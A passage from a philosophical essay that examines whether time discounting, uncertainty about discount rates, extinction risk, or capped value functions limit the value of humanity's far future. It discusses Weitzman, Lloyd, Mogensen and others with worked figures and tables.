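Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, defends discounting but argues that the weights must level off above zero. He thinks our duty to save people is stronger when they are closer to us in time. If the duty weakened exponentially towards zero, there would be some date so distant that we should save one person today rather than a billion people then. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, that date is about 21,000 years away. Lloyd finds it extremely implausible that we should make that choice, however distant the date. On his view, we owe everyone a general duty that does not weaken with distance in time,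 and closeness adds a special obligation to it.

If the weight on future years falls towards a positive minimum c, total value has no ceiling unless the flow of value itself dies away, because a constant flow F adds at least cF every year for ever. The distant future can outweigh the present even if c is tiny. If c is one in a million, the settled universe's 10²² stars count for at least as much as 10¹⁶ stars now, however late they come. They would count for less than one star today only if c were below 10⁻²².

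The usual objection to both shapes is that they lead people to reverse their plans. Suppose someone with the hyperbolic weights above can save either five people in 100 years or eight people in 200 years. Today the five count for 5/2 and the eight for 8/3, so they choose the eight. A century later the five count for 5 and the eight for 4, so they switch to the five, although only the date has changed. The economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that if people always measure delays from the present, only constant-rate discounting avoids such reversals. A rate of zero avoids them too.

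Goetz relied on this result when he called exponential discounting the only consistent kind, but it doesn't establish that much. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* separates the preferences someone has at one moment from the way those preferences change later. A person who would take $100 now over $120 in a week, but would wait the extra week if both payments were a year away, has not yet reversed anything. If she sticks to her plan when the year is up, nobody can exploit her. (The paper goes on to defend exponential weights on a different ground, a strict form of the view that position in time has no importance of its own.)

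A related point in one of the replies to Goetz is that weights attached to calendar dates, instead of distances from the present, never shift as time passes, so they can have any shape without causing reversals. But people in the year 3000 would then have to use a schedule that starts from our date, and it is hard to see why they should. Consistency over time thus rules out some combinations of views, but people who discount can be consistent without accepting a ceiling.

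### When the rate itself is uncertain

A person who is sure that the weights should be exponential may still be unsure of the rate. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed what follows. He was writing about interest rates, which are uncertain because nobody knows how productive capital will be in future centuries. If rate rⱼ has probability pⱼ, an extra dollar at date t has an expected present value of

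A(t) = Σ pⱼ e^(−rⱼt).

The effective discount rate at date t is the proportional rate at which A(t) falls, −A′(t)/A(t). This is a weighted average of the possible rates rⱼ, with weights pⱼe^(−rⱼt)/A(t). The weights on higher rates shrink exponentially relative to the weight on the lowest, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible rate, which may be zero.

Suppose that discount rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely. The effective rate starts at 3%. After a century, the 1% case supplies 98% of the expected value, and the effective rate has fallen to about 1.07%. After four centuries, the 1% case contributes about nine million times as much as the 5% case. Weitzman warned against the mistake of averaging the rates themselves, which would keep the effective rate at 3% throughout.

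If the lowest possible discount rate is above zero, total value still has a ceiling, but a higher one. Someone who gives a 99% chance to a rate of 1% and a 1% chance to a rate of 0.01% has a finite expected total for cubic settlement, but all but about a millionth of that total comes from the unlikely low rate. If there is a positive probability p that the rate is exactly zero, the average weight never falls below p, and the result is the same as with Lloyd's weights.

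Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied the idea to disagreement among experts. He asked 2,160 economists which rate to use in evaluating measures against climate change and fitted their answers with a gamma distribution, a humped curve with a long right tail. If rates follow a gamma distribution with shape a and scale parameter b, the average weight is

D(t) = (b/(b + t))^a,

and the effective rate at date t is a/(b + t). Even if every expert believes in a constant rate, their average weight is one of the steeper hyperbolic curves. The total under cubic settlement is

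6kb⁴ / [(a − 1)(a − 2)(a − 3)(a − 4)],

and it is finite only if a exceeds 4. Since a equals the square of the mean divided by the standard deviation, the ceiling survives only if the standard deviation of the rates is less than half their mean.

The economists Weitzman surveyed gave discount rates with a mean of 3.96% and a standard deviation of 2.94%, so a is about 1.8 and b is about 46 years. The standard deviation is about three-quarters of the mean, well above the limit. The table compares these weights with others. Totals in the middle columns are calculated on the assumption that the pattern of flow continues forever. The last column shows how many stars now would have the same weight as 10²² stars in 10 billion years.

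| Discount function | Total with constant flow F | Total with flow kt³ | 10²² stars in 10 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−0.001t) | 1,000F | 6k × 10¹² | effectively zero |
| (1 + t/46)^(−1.8), from Weitzman's survey | about 56F | infinite | about 7 million |
| 1/(1 + 0.01t) | infinite | infinite | 10¹⁴ |
| Exponential at first, levelling off at one in a million | infinite | infinite | 10¹⁶ |

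The survey's mean rate is forty times the 0.1% in the top row, yet the distant future counts for vastly more under the survey's answers. But these answers concern the rate for discounting consumption, which can be positive even for someone who gives all welfare equal weight, because an extra dollar does less for people in the future if they are richer. In an example from Weitzman's 2011 chapter, consumption grows by 2% a year, pure time preference is zero, and the right interest rate is 4%, almost exactly the survey's mean. The survey therefore cannot show how far economists would discount welfare. Neither can the rates in the climate policy dispute that *Discounting Disentangled* recounts, in which Nicholas Stern used a central rate of 1.4% and William Nordhaus a long-term rate of 4.5%.

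The survey by Drupp and his colleagues did ask about pure time preference, and its results give even less support for a ceiling. The answers had a median of 0.5% and a mean of 1.1%, which match a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of about 0.5. With that shape, even a constant flow of value has an infinite total. The fit is only rough, but the most common answer was exactly zero, so averaging the experts' discount weights would bring the rate for the far future down to zero whatever curve one fits to the other answers.

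Weitzman extended the argument to pure time preference in the 2011 chapter. In his model, the range of possible temperatures widens over time, and damage rises with the square of the temperature. He shows that even an infinitesimal probability of rates close to zero makes expected discounted damage tend towards infinity. As with settlement, this happens because there is a small chance of a very low rate and the quantity being discounted keeps growing.

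*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) explains that people with high discount rates put virtually no weight on the distant future, so gamma discounting largely disregards their opinion of it and follows the people who care about it. A person with a high rate could object that indifference to the year 10,000 is also a considered view. Weitzman's result is also limited if interest rates fluctuate but tend to return to a long-run average, because the effective rate then falls for centuries but does not keep falling over many millennia.

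That limit would not apply to uncertainty about which rate is morally correct, since the correct rate presumably doesn't drift back to an average. But moral uncertainty makes it unclear how to compare value across theories. Weitzman can average the value of later dollars because a dollar today is worth the same in every scenario of his model. Rival moral theories have no such common unit. If we assume that a happy year now has the same value on each theory, the theory with the lowest rate dominates. If we instead assume that the best attainable future has the same value on each, a theory with a 1% chance of being true gets only 1% of the weight, and a discounter who is 99% confident of a higher rate can keep something close to the original ceiling.

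## The moral reasons offered for discounting future welfare

Discounting puts a ceiling on total value only if the weights keep falling towards zero, and fall faster than the future grows. A moral defence of discounting therefore has to justify weights that fall in this way, not just some priority for nearer people. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, explains why most defences fall short. We owe a good deal to strangers alive today, and ties such as kinship, friendship and gratitude give us reasons to do more for some people. As those ties weaken over the generations, our concern should fall to what we owe a stranger, but no further.

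### Kinship

Mogensen starts from the common-sense view that we may favour our children strongly and our grandchildren a little less. The next generation is made up of our children, nephews and nieces, so perhaps each generation should have less weight than the one before. He calls this discounting for kinship, and he counts as kin anyone people treat as family, related by blood or not. When people are born matters only because later descendants are usually more distant relatives.

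Parfit raised two objections to using kinship to defend a standard discount rate. The first was that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harms. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, because many people would turn a runaway trolley away from five strangers and towards one, but not towards their own child. He adds that a climate policy changes who is born over the following centuries, so on some accounts of harm it harms none of those people, since they would not otherwise have existed.

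Parfit's second objection was that a constant rate would eventually give our own descendants less weight than living strangers. Mogensen accepts this and gives up the constant rate. At 1.5% a year, the rate of pure time preference that Nordhaus used, welfare 500 years from now counts about 1/1,710 as much as welfare today. We could accept that weight only if we would also favour one of ourselves over 1,710 strangers alive today, which he thinks would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". A declining rate can lead later generations to reverse our plans, but he doesn't count this as irrational, because successive generations are different people with different loyalties, and two people who disagree are not being inconsistent.

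Kinship also seems unable to support a single rate for everyone, because most future people will be strangers to any one of us. Mogensen answers with an example in which two mothers, Hiroko and Nadezhda, can together save two of three drowning people: Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer saving both children to saving her own child and the stranger. Together, though, they have most reason to save both children. Humanity as a whole may likewise have reason to favour the next generation, who are all its children, over later ones. Mogensen leaves open what sort of group humanity is and how its reasons bear on what its members should do.

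Nobody alive is a stranger from this collective standpoint, but Mogensen argues that the weight given to future welfare still has a lower limit. He credits Alex Dietz with the argument that we might have discovered human beings living on another planet, and the accident that we haven't should not affect how steeply we discount our descendants. Mogensen concludes that, leaving extinction risk aside, the weight should probably never drop below 1/500.

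With a minimum of 1/500, the 10²² stars of the affectable universe count for at least as much as 2 × 10¹⁹ stars today, however late people settle them. The minimum also cancels out of any comparison between two distant futures, so it doesn't change how much better one is than the other. Mogensen accepts that large populations in the far future could dominate our decisions, and that present people may have to make very great sacrifices for them.

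### Closeness in time itself

Lloyd defends a bolder view, Robust Temporalism, on which closeness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. In his main example, a woman trapped for life in a bunker can deactivate only one of two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people he discussed the case with thought she should save the 5,000.

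He also reinterprets a 2003 survey by the psychologist Shane Frederick. Critics of discounting cite the 64% of respondents who called a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years "equally bad". But in another question, the median respondent judged saving 100 lives this year equal to saving 324 lives in a hundred years, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Given a choice between saving 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years, or 55 now and 105 in 25 years, 54% chose the first option, although it saves fewer lives in total. These answers are weak support for discounting, since Frederick himself worried that the questions suggested the expected answer.

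To explain why time should matter, Lloyd defines a person's *region of moral concern* as everything they could still influence without exceeding the speed of light. The woman in the bunker shares almost all of her region with the residents of the first town. She shares less with the second missile's victims, because seventy years of events will have passed out of their reach by the time it is due to fire. Lloyd thinks that sharing a field of responsibility is a bond between people, as shared nationality is, and that it creates special obligations. He also argues that the account does not lead to discounting by distance in space when lives are at stake, because any two people the woman could save at the same date have regions that overlap equally with hers, wherever they live.

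This argument depends on how we measure overlap, which Lloyd says he doesn't yet know how to define, partly because spacetime may be unbounded. One obvious measure, the number of galaxies someone can still reach, would justify almost no discounting. It falls by about one part in five billion a year, or roughly one part in 70 million over seventy years. To justify saving 5,000 people now instead of 6,000 in seventy years, the weight given to later lives would have to fall by more than a sixth over that period.

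Other critics doubt that the relation has any moral importance. Riedener imagines that the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. You would have no less reason to buy a present for your partner's birthday the next day, even though it would be a thousand years away. Beard and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, object that people alive today might have owned slaves and would then owe those slaves reparations, a duty that later generations could never share. It seems absurd that contemporaries should owe one another more merely because they could have had this duty in common.

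Beings who can suffer but cannot act morally have no region of moral concern, so we owe them only the general duty that keeps Lloyd's weights above zero. Weights of that shape can lead people to reverse their plans. Lloyd defends this with the example of a man who is married to an archaeologist and wants to endow a museum for her discoveries. An oracle tells him that she will die and that he will later marry a cancer researcher, whose work he will then have most reason to support. He has a moral reason now to prevent himself from changing his plan, even though changing it later would not be wrong. Obligations to particular people can change in this way without anyone being confused.

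How low the weights go affects what donors should do. On the most favourable estimate Lloyd considers, $3,500 spent on preventing biotechnology from causing extinction adds 500 future lives in expectation, while the same sum saves one life from malaria. He thinks the lowest weight might well be below 1/500, in which case the donor should fight malaria. But the figure of 500 depends on how many people could live in the future. If settling other stars made the expected number of future people a billion times larger, the weight would have to be below one in 500 billion for the donor to still choose malaria.

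### Fair shares of care

Beard and Kaczmarek call it absurd to think that present welfare is worth more than future welfare, but they argue that present welfare has a stronger claim on our concern because influence runs only forwards in time. We can help both our contemporaries and our descendants, but our descendants cannot help us.

Beard and Kaczmarek compare this to a mining disaster in which miners are trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from A to B. Rescuers in either shaft can reach the miners in B, but only rescuers in A can reach the miners in A. If every rescuer showed equal concern for all the trapped miners, those in B would receive more care in total. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that rescuers in A should favour the miners in A, because they think it matters most that everyone receives an equal amount of care, not that each of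 us cares equally about everyone.

They don't state a discount function, and their principle may prove too much. Suppose every generation is the same size and has the same amount of care to give. The first generation can receive only its own care, so equal shares require it to keep everything for itself. The second then has to do the same, and so on. Every later generation would have zero weight in our decisions. This would put a ceiling on the value of the future, but it would also leave children with no claim on their parents' generation. To avoid that result, they would have to accept something looser than equal shares, and their principle doesn't determine how much looser.

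The argument also depends on someone else being able to help later people if we don't. Beard and Kaczmarek acknowledge the problem of future people who could help but won't, and leave it for later work. If humanity goes extinct this century, nobody later can repair the loss. If the first wave of settlers takes all the reachable stars for good, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think possible, later generations cannot reverse that either. Decisions that affect these outcomes resemble a rescue in shaft A, where only the people present can act.

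Their other argument is about sharing burdens fairly. A miner climbing out of a shaft passes many trapped colleagues and could help them more easily than people on the surface could, but it still seems unfair to leave the whole rescue to her. Similarly, present people can often help the future efficiently by investing early, but this should not oblige them to give up nearly everything. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest using the long-term interest rate as a test, so that present people should make a sacrifice only if the future benefit exceeds it by more than the return on an ordinary investment.

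Applied over long periods, that test has the same effect as exponential discounting. At an interest rate of 4%, a benefit in a thousand years would have to be about 10¹⁷ times as large as the sacrifice made for it today. If the rate stayed constant, the weights would fall fast enough to put a ceiling on the weighted total. But the weights would measure how much sacrifice we can fairly demand, and a benefit that fails the test may still be enormous.

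Beard and Kaczmarek maintain that a pure time preference would weaken our obligation to prevent extinction only slightly, but this is true only for some discount functions. If the weight given to welfare falls by 1% a year and the amount of welfare each year is constant, the loss from extinction shrinks from perhaps billions of years of welfare to about a century's worth.

Some views also count merely possible people for less than existing ones. The strictest of these counts only people alive now. The weight on future welfare then falls with background mortality, about 0.8% a year, and reaches zero when the last of us dies. If there is a limit to how good a life can be, this view does put a ceiling on the value of the future, but by ignoring everyone born after today. A milder view gives possible people a fixed fraction of full weight, which scales down the value of the future without limiting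 it.

### Caring about lives we cannot imagine

Riedener looks for reasons to care less about people in the distant future than about living strangers. He assumes that a good life consists at least partly of objective goods such as friendship, achievement and virtue, and that lives a million years from now will contain goods we can't imagine. As a stand-in for these unimaginable goods, he invents "schmusic", an art in which performers move magnets around an audience that can sense magnetic fields.

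His first reason is authenticity. Leah, for example, teaches Zen in Melbourne, but finds meditation tedious and doesn't really believe the philosophy. Something is wrong with a life like hers, built around a value she doesn't appreciate. Someone who works for the sake of the far future is even further from appreciating the value they serve, because they don't know which goods they are promoting and can only hope that people will live well, whatever that turns out to involve.

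The second reason concerns meaning. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, with great devotion. Imani's happy life gives more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because Imani's virtues and interests express her mother's care. Riedener thinks this would be true even if Egan's accidental influence on Imani's life were just as great. Someone who pays for AI safety research and so helps a person flourish in a million years is in Egan's position.

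These reasons don't yield a discount function, because they depend on how unfamiliar and uncontrollable a life is, not on its date. The reason based on unfamiliarity also disappears if pleasure is the only good, since we can appreciate pleasure whoever feels it. A critic might object that even if the chance that our descendants will live much as we do is only one in ten thousand, the expected number of such people is about 100 billion. Riedener replies that the chance may well be smaller, and that our influence on these people would be mostly accidental anyway.

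Riedener sees that giving distant people a fixed lower weight would not be enough, because a large enough number of them would still dominate even if each counted for a hundred-thousandth as much as one of us. So he claims that in some contexts our contemporaries take priority whatever the numbers. He applies this to a person's life as a whole. A person may do a good deal for the far future, and probably should do more than most people do now, but need not treat everything else as a tie-breaker. It is less clear how this applies to governments. Riedener opens with a choice by the United States between helping Ukraine and investing in AI safety, but a state doesn't have a life that could become inauthentic or lose its meaning.

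Absolute priority would create a ceiling if it applied to the value of outcomes, because no future, however large, could then be worth more than certain present goods. But Riedener explicitly allows that actions for the far future may do more good than the ones we have most reason to choose.

### Limits on duty and limits on value

The usual philosophical objection to pure time preference is that a date can't make someone's welfare less important. Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, replies that this objection assumes a commitment economists need not accept. Mogensen, who endorses the point, describes the commitment as the view that a social welfare function, the formula that adds up everyone's weighted utility, has to rank outcomes impartially. Economists kept the mathematical form of Ramsey's theory, but they didn't have to keep his utilitarianism.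 They can use the formula to express what the present generation may favour. Giving later people's utility less weight then doesn't imply that they matter less, just as a man's devotion to his wife doesn't imply that other people matter less.

Kelleher concludes that pure time preference might be defensible in some circumstances, but he ends with an argument that, if sound, would rule out its usual form. On Lloyd's reading, Kelleher is attracted to the view that we may sometimes put nearer people first but does not quite defend it.

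This reply preserves the case for discounting but not the case for a ceiling on the value of the future. If the weights express how far we may favour some people over others, the weighted sum measures the strength of people's claims on us and no longer measures the value of the future. Lloyd says explicitly that his claim is about duty, so he can say that the 64% of respondents in Frederick's survey who called the two deaths equally bad did not contradict him.

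A mother may save her own child instead of five strangers, but five deaths are still worse than one. Similarly, the present generation may be justified in choosing a common-sense utopia on Earth if settling the stars would require great sacrifices from it. But on a linear theory, the world would then contain only about 1/10²² of the value it could have had.

Partiality is also largely optional. Mogensen thinks that we may put our own welfare before our descendants' but don't have to. He thinks we must favour nearer descendants over later ones to some degree, but by much less than we are allowed to. A parent may buy their child an expensive present instead of a cheaper one plus a donation to children in extreme poverty. The purchase implies that the child's welfare has hundreds or thousands of times the weight of a stranger's, but nobody thinks the parent has to make it. So a generation may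 usually choose to sacrifice a great deal for the far future. Lloyd goes further and holds that we must sometimes save the smaller, nearer group.

A discounter could answer that value is relative, so that an outcome can be better relative to us and worse relative to people in the year 3000. There might then be a ceiling on value relative to us. But people at different dates would rank the same futures differently unless the discount rate were constant. The arguments from kinship and closeness in time support weights that level off instead of falling at a constant rate, so neither gives us a single ranking of futures with a ceiling.

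### The chance that welfare occurs

The risk of extinction is a different kind of reason to give later welfare less weight, because that welfare may never exist. In his review of the economics of climate change, Stern used a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% as his entire rate of pure time preference. A life that does occur then counts in full, and welfare at each date is weighted only by the probability that humanity still exists. At 0.1% a year, that probability is about 90% after a century and about one in 22,000 after 10,000 years.

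Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (2020), state when this gives a finite total. Let S(t) be the probability that humanity survives to generation t, and N(t) the number of people in that generation if it does. There are two conditions:

1. The expected number of people who will ever live, Σ S(t)N(t), is finite.
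2. Each person's lifetime utility lies between fixed limits, such as −B and B.

Expected total utility then cannot exceed B times the expected number of people. This limit applies only to a given prospect. Prospects with better chances of survival or more people in each generation have higher limits, and there is no highest one, so value itself has no ceiling. An outcome in which humanity survives and fills the affectable universe is exactly as good as it would have been without the risk. Doubling the number of equally happy people in every outcome still doubles the expected value, so the theory remains linear.

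*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) derives the discount rates that follow from a constant yearly extinction risk M and a constant yearly chance m that any individual dies. A selfish person discounts for both, because either would end their life. The result is different for someone who cares about a whole family line or about humanity, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. If b is the birth rate, the population grows each year by a factor 1 + n = (1 + b)(1 − m). The table adds an example in which M is 0.1%, m is 1% and the population is constant.

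| Whose utility is included | Discount factor (next year's weight as a share of this year's) | Yearly discount rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | (1 − M)(1 − m) | 1.1% |
| A family line, or humanity in the long run | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 0.1% |
| A line of genes | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α | 0.6% if α = ½ |

The exponent α, which lies between 0 and 1, reflects the fact that a child carries only about half of a parent's genes.

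In the middle row, where utility per person is constant, the expected total is finite only if (1 − M)(1 + n) is less than 1. With a risk of 0.1%, the total would be infinite if the population grew by just over 0.1% a year for ever. Growiec and Prettner note that the condition may fail when the risk is very low, but they expect other sources of discounting to restore it. The second of the two conditions above is necessary because, even with a constant population, the total would be infinite if utility per person rose by 0.2% a year without limit.

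The paradox in the title is that people who recognise a greater risk of extinction become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will reduce the risk, and this exception is large. If M is the annual risk of extinction, and population and utility per person are constant, the expected future is worth 1/M years at the present flow. Removing the risk for one year saves a fraction M of this, which is one year's worth of value whether the risk is high or low. The paradox is stronger for lasting reductions. Permanently halving the risk adds another 1/M years, which is a tenth as much when the risk starts at 1% as when it starts at 0.1%.

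All these results assume that the yearly risk never changes. It could fall. A war or pandemic that destroys one settled planet need not reach another a thousand light years away, so a civilisation spread over many stars might be much harder to destroy. If h(t) is the risk per year at time t, the probability of surviving to year T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀^T h(t) dt).

The risk starts at 0.1% a year in every row of the next table. The fourth column gives the expected total for a constant flow of value, measured in years of that flow. The last column assumes that value grows with the cube of time, as it would if space were settled at a constant speed.

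| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Chance of surviving 10 billion years | Expected total, constant flow | Expected total, cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 0.005% | effectively zero | 1,000 | finite |
| 0.1% ÷ √(1 + t/1,000) | 1% | effectively zero | 1,500 | finite |
| 0.1% ÷ (1 + t/1,000) | 9% | one in 10 million | infinite | infinite |
| Halves every 1,000 years | 24% | 24% | infinite | infinite |

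The second row shows that the total can stay finite if the risk falls slowly enough. If the risk eventually falls as L/t, the chance of survival falls in proportion to t^(−L). As with hyperbolic weights, the total is then finite only if L is above 1 for a constant flow and above 4 for cubic growth. If the risk falls faster than 1/t, both totals are infinite. When the risk halves every thousand years, the risks over all future time add up to a finite amount, which leaves a 24% chance that humanity never goes extinct.

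Nobody knows which of these patterns is right, and the optimistic ones make up most of the expected total for the same reason that low discount rates do. The affectable universe's limited resources may keep the total finite, but that limit comes from physics and is very high. If there is a 10% chance that humanity becomes practically safe and settles all 10²² stars, the expected number of settled stars is at least 10²¹.

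## Capping value by region: the whole universe, our part of it, or each part separately

A theory can give every date equal weight and still put a ceiling on the value of the future, if value doesn't simply add up across space. The result depends on where the limit applies. Suppose we measure value in solar systems as good as the common-sense utopia. Let x be the number that humanity and its descendants create, and let B, the background, be the number that exist elsewhere whatever we do. Let v be a function with a ceiling of 1, such as v(x) = x/(x + ¼), under which one solar system has 80% of the greatest possible value.

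| Proposal | Value of the future | Bounded in principle? | Saturating within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cap on the whole universe | v(B + x) | yes | depends on v and B |
| Count only what we can affect, with no cap | x | no | no |
| Cap on the difference humanity makes | v(x) | yes | yes, if the cap is low |
| Cap on each separate region, then add | v(x₁) + v(x₂) + … | only if the number of regions has a limit | only if the cap is low and we can reach very few regions |
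| Cap on each of N regions, then average | (v(x₁) + v(x₂) + …)/N | yes | only if the cap is low and we can reach very few regions |

Here xᵢ is the number of flourishing solar systems in region i, and a cap is low if the value of a few such systems nearly reaches it.

Counting only what we can affect leaves out the background but doesn't cap value. This is attractive because the total can stay finite even if the rest of the universe contains infinitely many good lives. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that under many extensions of a linear theory to an infinite universe, we can likewise reason as if only the part we can affect existed, provided that part is finite. They make an exception for improbable physical scenarios in which our actions have infinite predictable effects. Within the part we can affect, value is still proportional to x, and there is no limit to how much better a possible world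 could be if its inhabitants could reach more stars.

### One cap on the whole universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural kind of bounded theory caps the value of the whole universe, but they argue that such a theory is linear in practice. According to leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, so there are very probably vast numbers of other civilisations. Anything Earth's descendants do would therefore cover only a short, nearly straight stretch of the value curve, and each star we settle should add almost as much value as the one before.

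The background could be enormous. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on choice under risk, cites an estimate that the universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part, with 99% confidence, and adds that no cosmologist is known to have proposed an upper limit. The affectable universe is only about 4.5% of the observable universe by volume, so on that estimate the whole is at least 170 times as large as the part we can affect. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, conclude that the background is infinite.

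Whether a large background makes a capped theory linear depends on the shape of the cap. The calculation that shows this is simple, but it is not a published result. Take x/(x + K) first. Adding x to a background of B raises the value of the universe by

xK / ((B + K)(B + K + x)).

Moorhouse and MacAskill are right about this function. If x is small compared with B + K, the denominator hardly changes as x grows, so the added value is nearly proportional to x. Suppose the universe has the minimum size given above and other civilisations fill the rest of it as densely as we could fill our part. B is then about 1.7 × 10²⁴. Even if K is only ¼, settling half of our 10²² stars would add 50.1% as much value as settling all of them, and the common-sense utopia would add about 10⁻²² as much.

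Now take 1 − e^(−x/K). The added value is

e^(−B/K) (1 − e^(−x/K)).

The background only rescales every option, so the curve bends as it would if nothing else existed. If K is 0.62, the common-sense utopia is worth 80% of full settlement whether B is zero or 10²⁴.

The argument fails here because whether a stretch of curve counts as short depends on how sharply the curve bends. A standard measure of the bend is −v″/v′, the rate at which the slope falls divided by the slope, which economists use to measure risk aversion. Under x/(x + K) it equals 2/(B + K) at the background level B, so it shrinks as the background grows. Under the exponential function it is always 1/K. Under a hard cap, value rises in proportion to x until x reaches K and then stays constant, so if the background already exceeds K, nothing we do has any value.

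Moorhouse and MacAskill could reply that the exponential function is a special case with strange implications. When K is 0.62, every flourishing solar system elsewhere divides the value of everything we could do by five. This doesn't change how our options compare if we know how many such systems there are, but it matters a great deal if we don't. Suppose there are equally likely to be none or ten. One project would create a single common-sense utopia, but only if there are none, while another would create fifty, but only if there are ten. The first project is about eight million times as good as the second. Someone who held this theory would have to plan almost entirely for the emptiest universe they think possible.

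So a cap on the value of the whole universe can produce the verdict that makes bounded theories attractive, but only with a particular family of functions, and our choices then depend on guesses about distant aliens. If the universe contains infinite value, both functions put it at the ceiling whatever we do. To rank our options in that case, the theorist has to compare them for a finite B and then let B grow, which preserves the contrast between the two functions.

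### A cap on the difference humanity makes

A theorist can instead cap the difference humanity makes, so that distant civilisations don't matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this kind of view, only what happens inside our bubble counts, however many others there are. If v(x) = x/(x + ¼), the common-sense utopia is worth 80% of the attainable value, whatever the rest of the universe is like.

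This causes problems when the state of the world is uncertain. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) defines the difference an act makes as how much better the outcome is than if the agent had done nothing. It then considers people who are averse to risk in that difference, including anyone who caps it. In the paper's example, someone chooses between options A and B before a fair coin lands, and s is a small positive bonus.

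| Option | Goodness of the world: heads | Goodness of the world: tails | Difference made: heads | Difference made: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + s | 0 | 20 + s |

1. Option A gives equal chances of a world with goodness 10 and a world with goodness 20.
2. Option B gives equal chances of 10 and 20 + s, so it stochastically dominates A.
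3. The difference made by A is certain to be 10. The difference made by B is either nothing or 20 + s.
4. Anyone averse to risk in the difference they make, whose preferences have no sudden jumps, will therefore prefer A if s is small enough.

Greaves and colleagues conclude that such a preference cannot come from pure concern for how good the world is. They illustrate it with the square root of the difference, which has no ceiling. With that function, A is better only if s is below 20 (a footnote in the paper gives 2.5, which does not fit the paper's own figures). A ceiling makes the problem worse. If a difference of d is worth d/(d + 10), option A is worth exactly 0.5. Option B is worth half of a number below 1, so A is better however large s is. An agent with this cap would turn down an improvement of any size in the world's prospects because it would occur in the state where they had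 already made a large difference.

A group of such agents can also defeat its own purpose. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people, Rio and Renzo, who can each choose a safe option that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, or a risky one that saves four lives or none. If both take the risk, exactly one will succeed. Each prefers the safe option because it guarantees that they personally make a difference. Together they then save four lives and do two small harms. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved four lives for certain and harmed nobody.

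The same thing could happen among civilisations. Suppose that ten million civilisations that will never meet each choose between the guaranteed common-sense utopia and the 0.001% gamble, with independent chances of success. If all of them play safe, there will be ten million flourishing solar systems. If all of them gamble, about a hundred will succeed, and there will be about 10²⁴ flourishing solar systems. The chance that none succeeds is less than one in 10⁴³. Playing safe is collectively worse only if the universe keeps getting better with the number of flourishing solar systems, but a theory that caps only the difference each civilisation makes gives no reason to deny that.

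Greaves and colleagues do not call these preferences wrong, and they discuss whether a desire for a more meaningful life could justify them. But such a justification, like Kelleher's defence of discounting, would make the cap a fact about what humanity has reason to do, not about how good the future is.

A better reply keeps the cap and changes how we measure the difference an option makes. *Better difference-making views*, a forum post, suggests sorting each option's outcomes before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which outcome occurs in which state of the world. In the coin example, the sorted outcomes of doing nothing are 0 and 10, those of A are 10 and 20, and those of B are 10 and 20 + s. If we compare worst with worst and best with best, A makes differences of 10 and 10, and B makes differences of 10 and 10 + s, so B is now better, as it should be.

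This answers the objection, but it may also undo the reason for having a cap. A view that respects stochastic dominance is open to Wilkinson's argument that a gamble can dominate a sure benefit if the background is uncertain enough. *Exceeding Expectations* gives a reason to think our uncertainty may be that wide. It derives a prior distribution on which the probability density for a universe of volume V is proportional to V^(−5/3), so the chance that the universe exceeds a given volume falls only a hundredfold when the volume rises a thousandfold. Evidence could narrow this prior, but if it doesn't, someone who sorts outcomes may have to prefer the 0.001% gamble to the common-sense utopia.

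It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for a whole species. Greaves and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that the idea makes sense. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, the natural zero is human extinction. But if aliens would settle our part of space without us, the difference humanity makes could be small or even negative. The forum post proposes treating other options as baselines too, but notes that in most versions the ranking of two options can then depend on whether a third is available.

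### Capping happiness and suffering separately

Even if a cap on the difference humanity makes survives these objections, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it usually isn't easygoing, because a large civilisation will contain bad things as well as good ones. Let g be the amount of good and b the amount of bad, both measured in solar systems, so that one unit of each would cancel out on a linear theory. A theorist can cap the two separately, so that the future is worth v(g) − v(b), or subtract b from g and cap the result, so that it is worth v(g − b). The table applies both methods to v(n) = n/(n + ¼), with v(−n) = −v(n) for negative totals.

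| Future | Capped separately | Capped jointly |
|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10²² stars, all good | 1 | 1 |
| 10²² stars, one of them bad | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10²² stars, 1% of them bad | about 0 | 1 |
| Half good, half bad | 0 | 0 |
| Half good, half bad, plus one common-sense utopia | about 0 | 0.8 |

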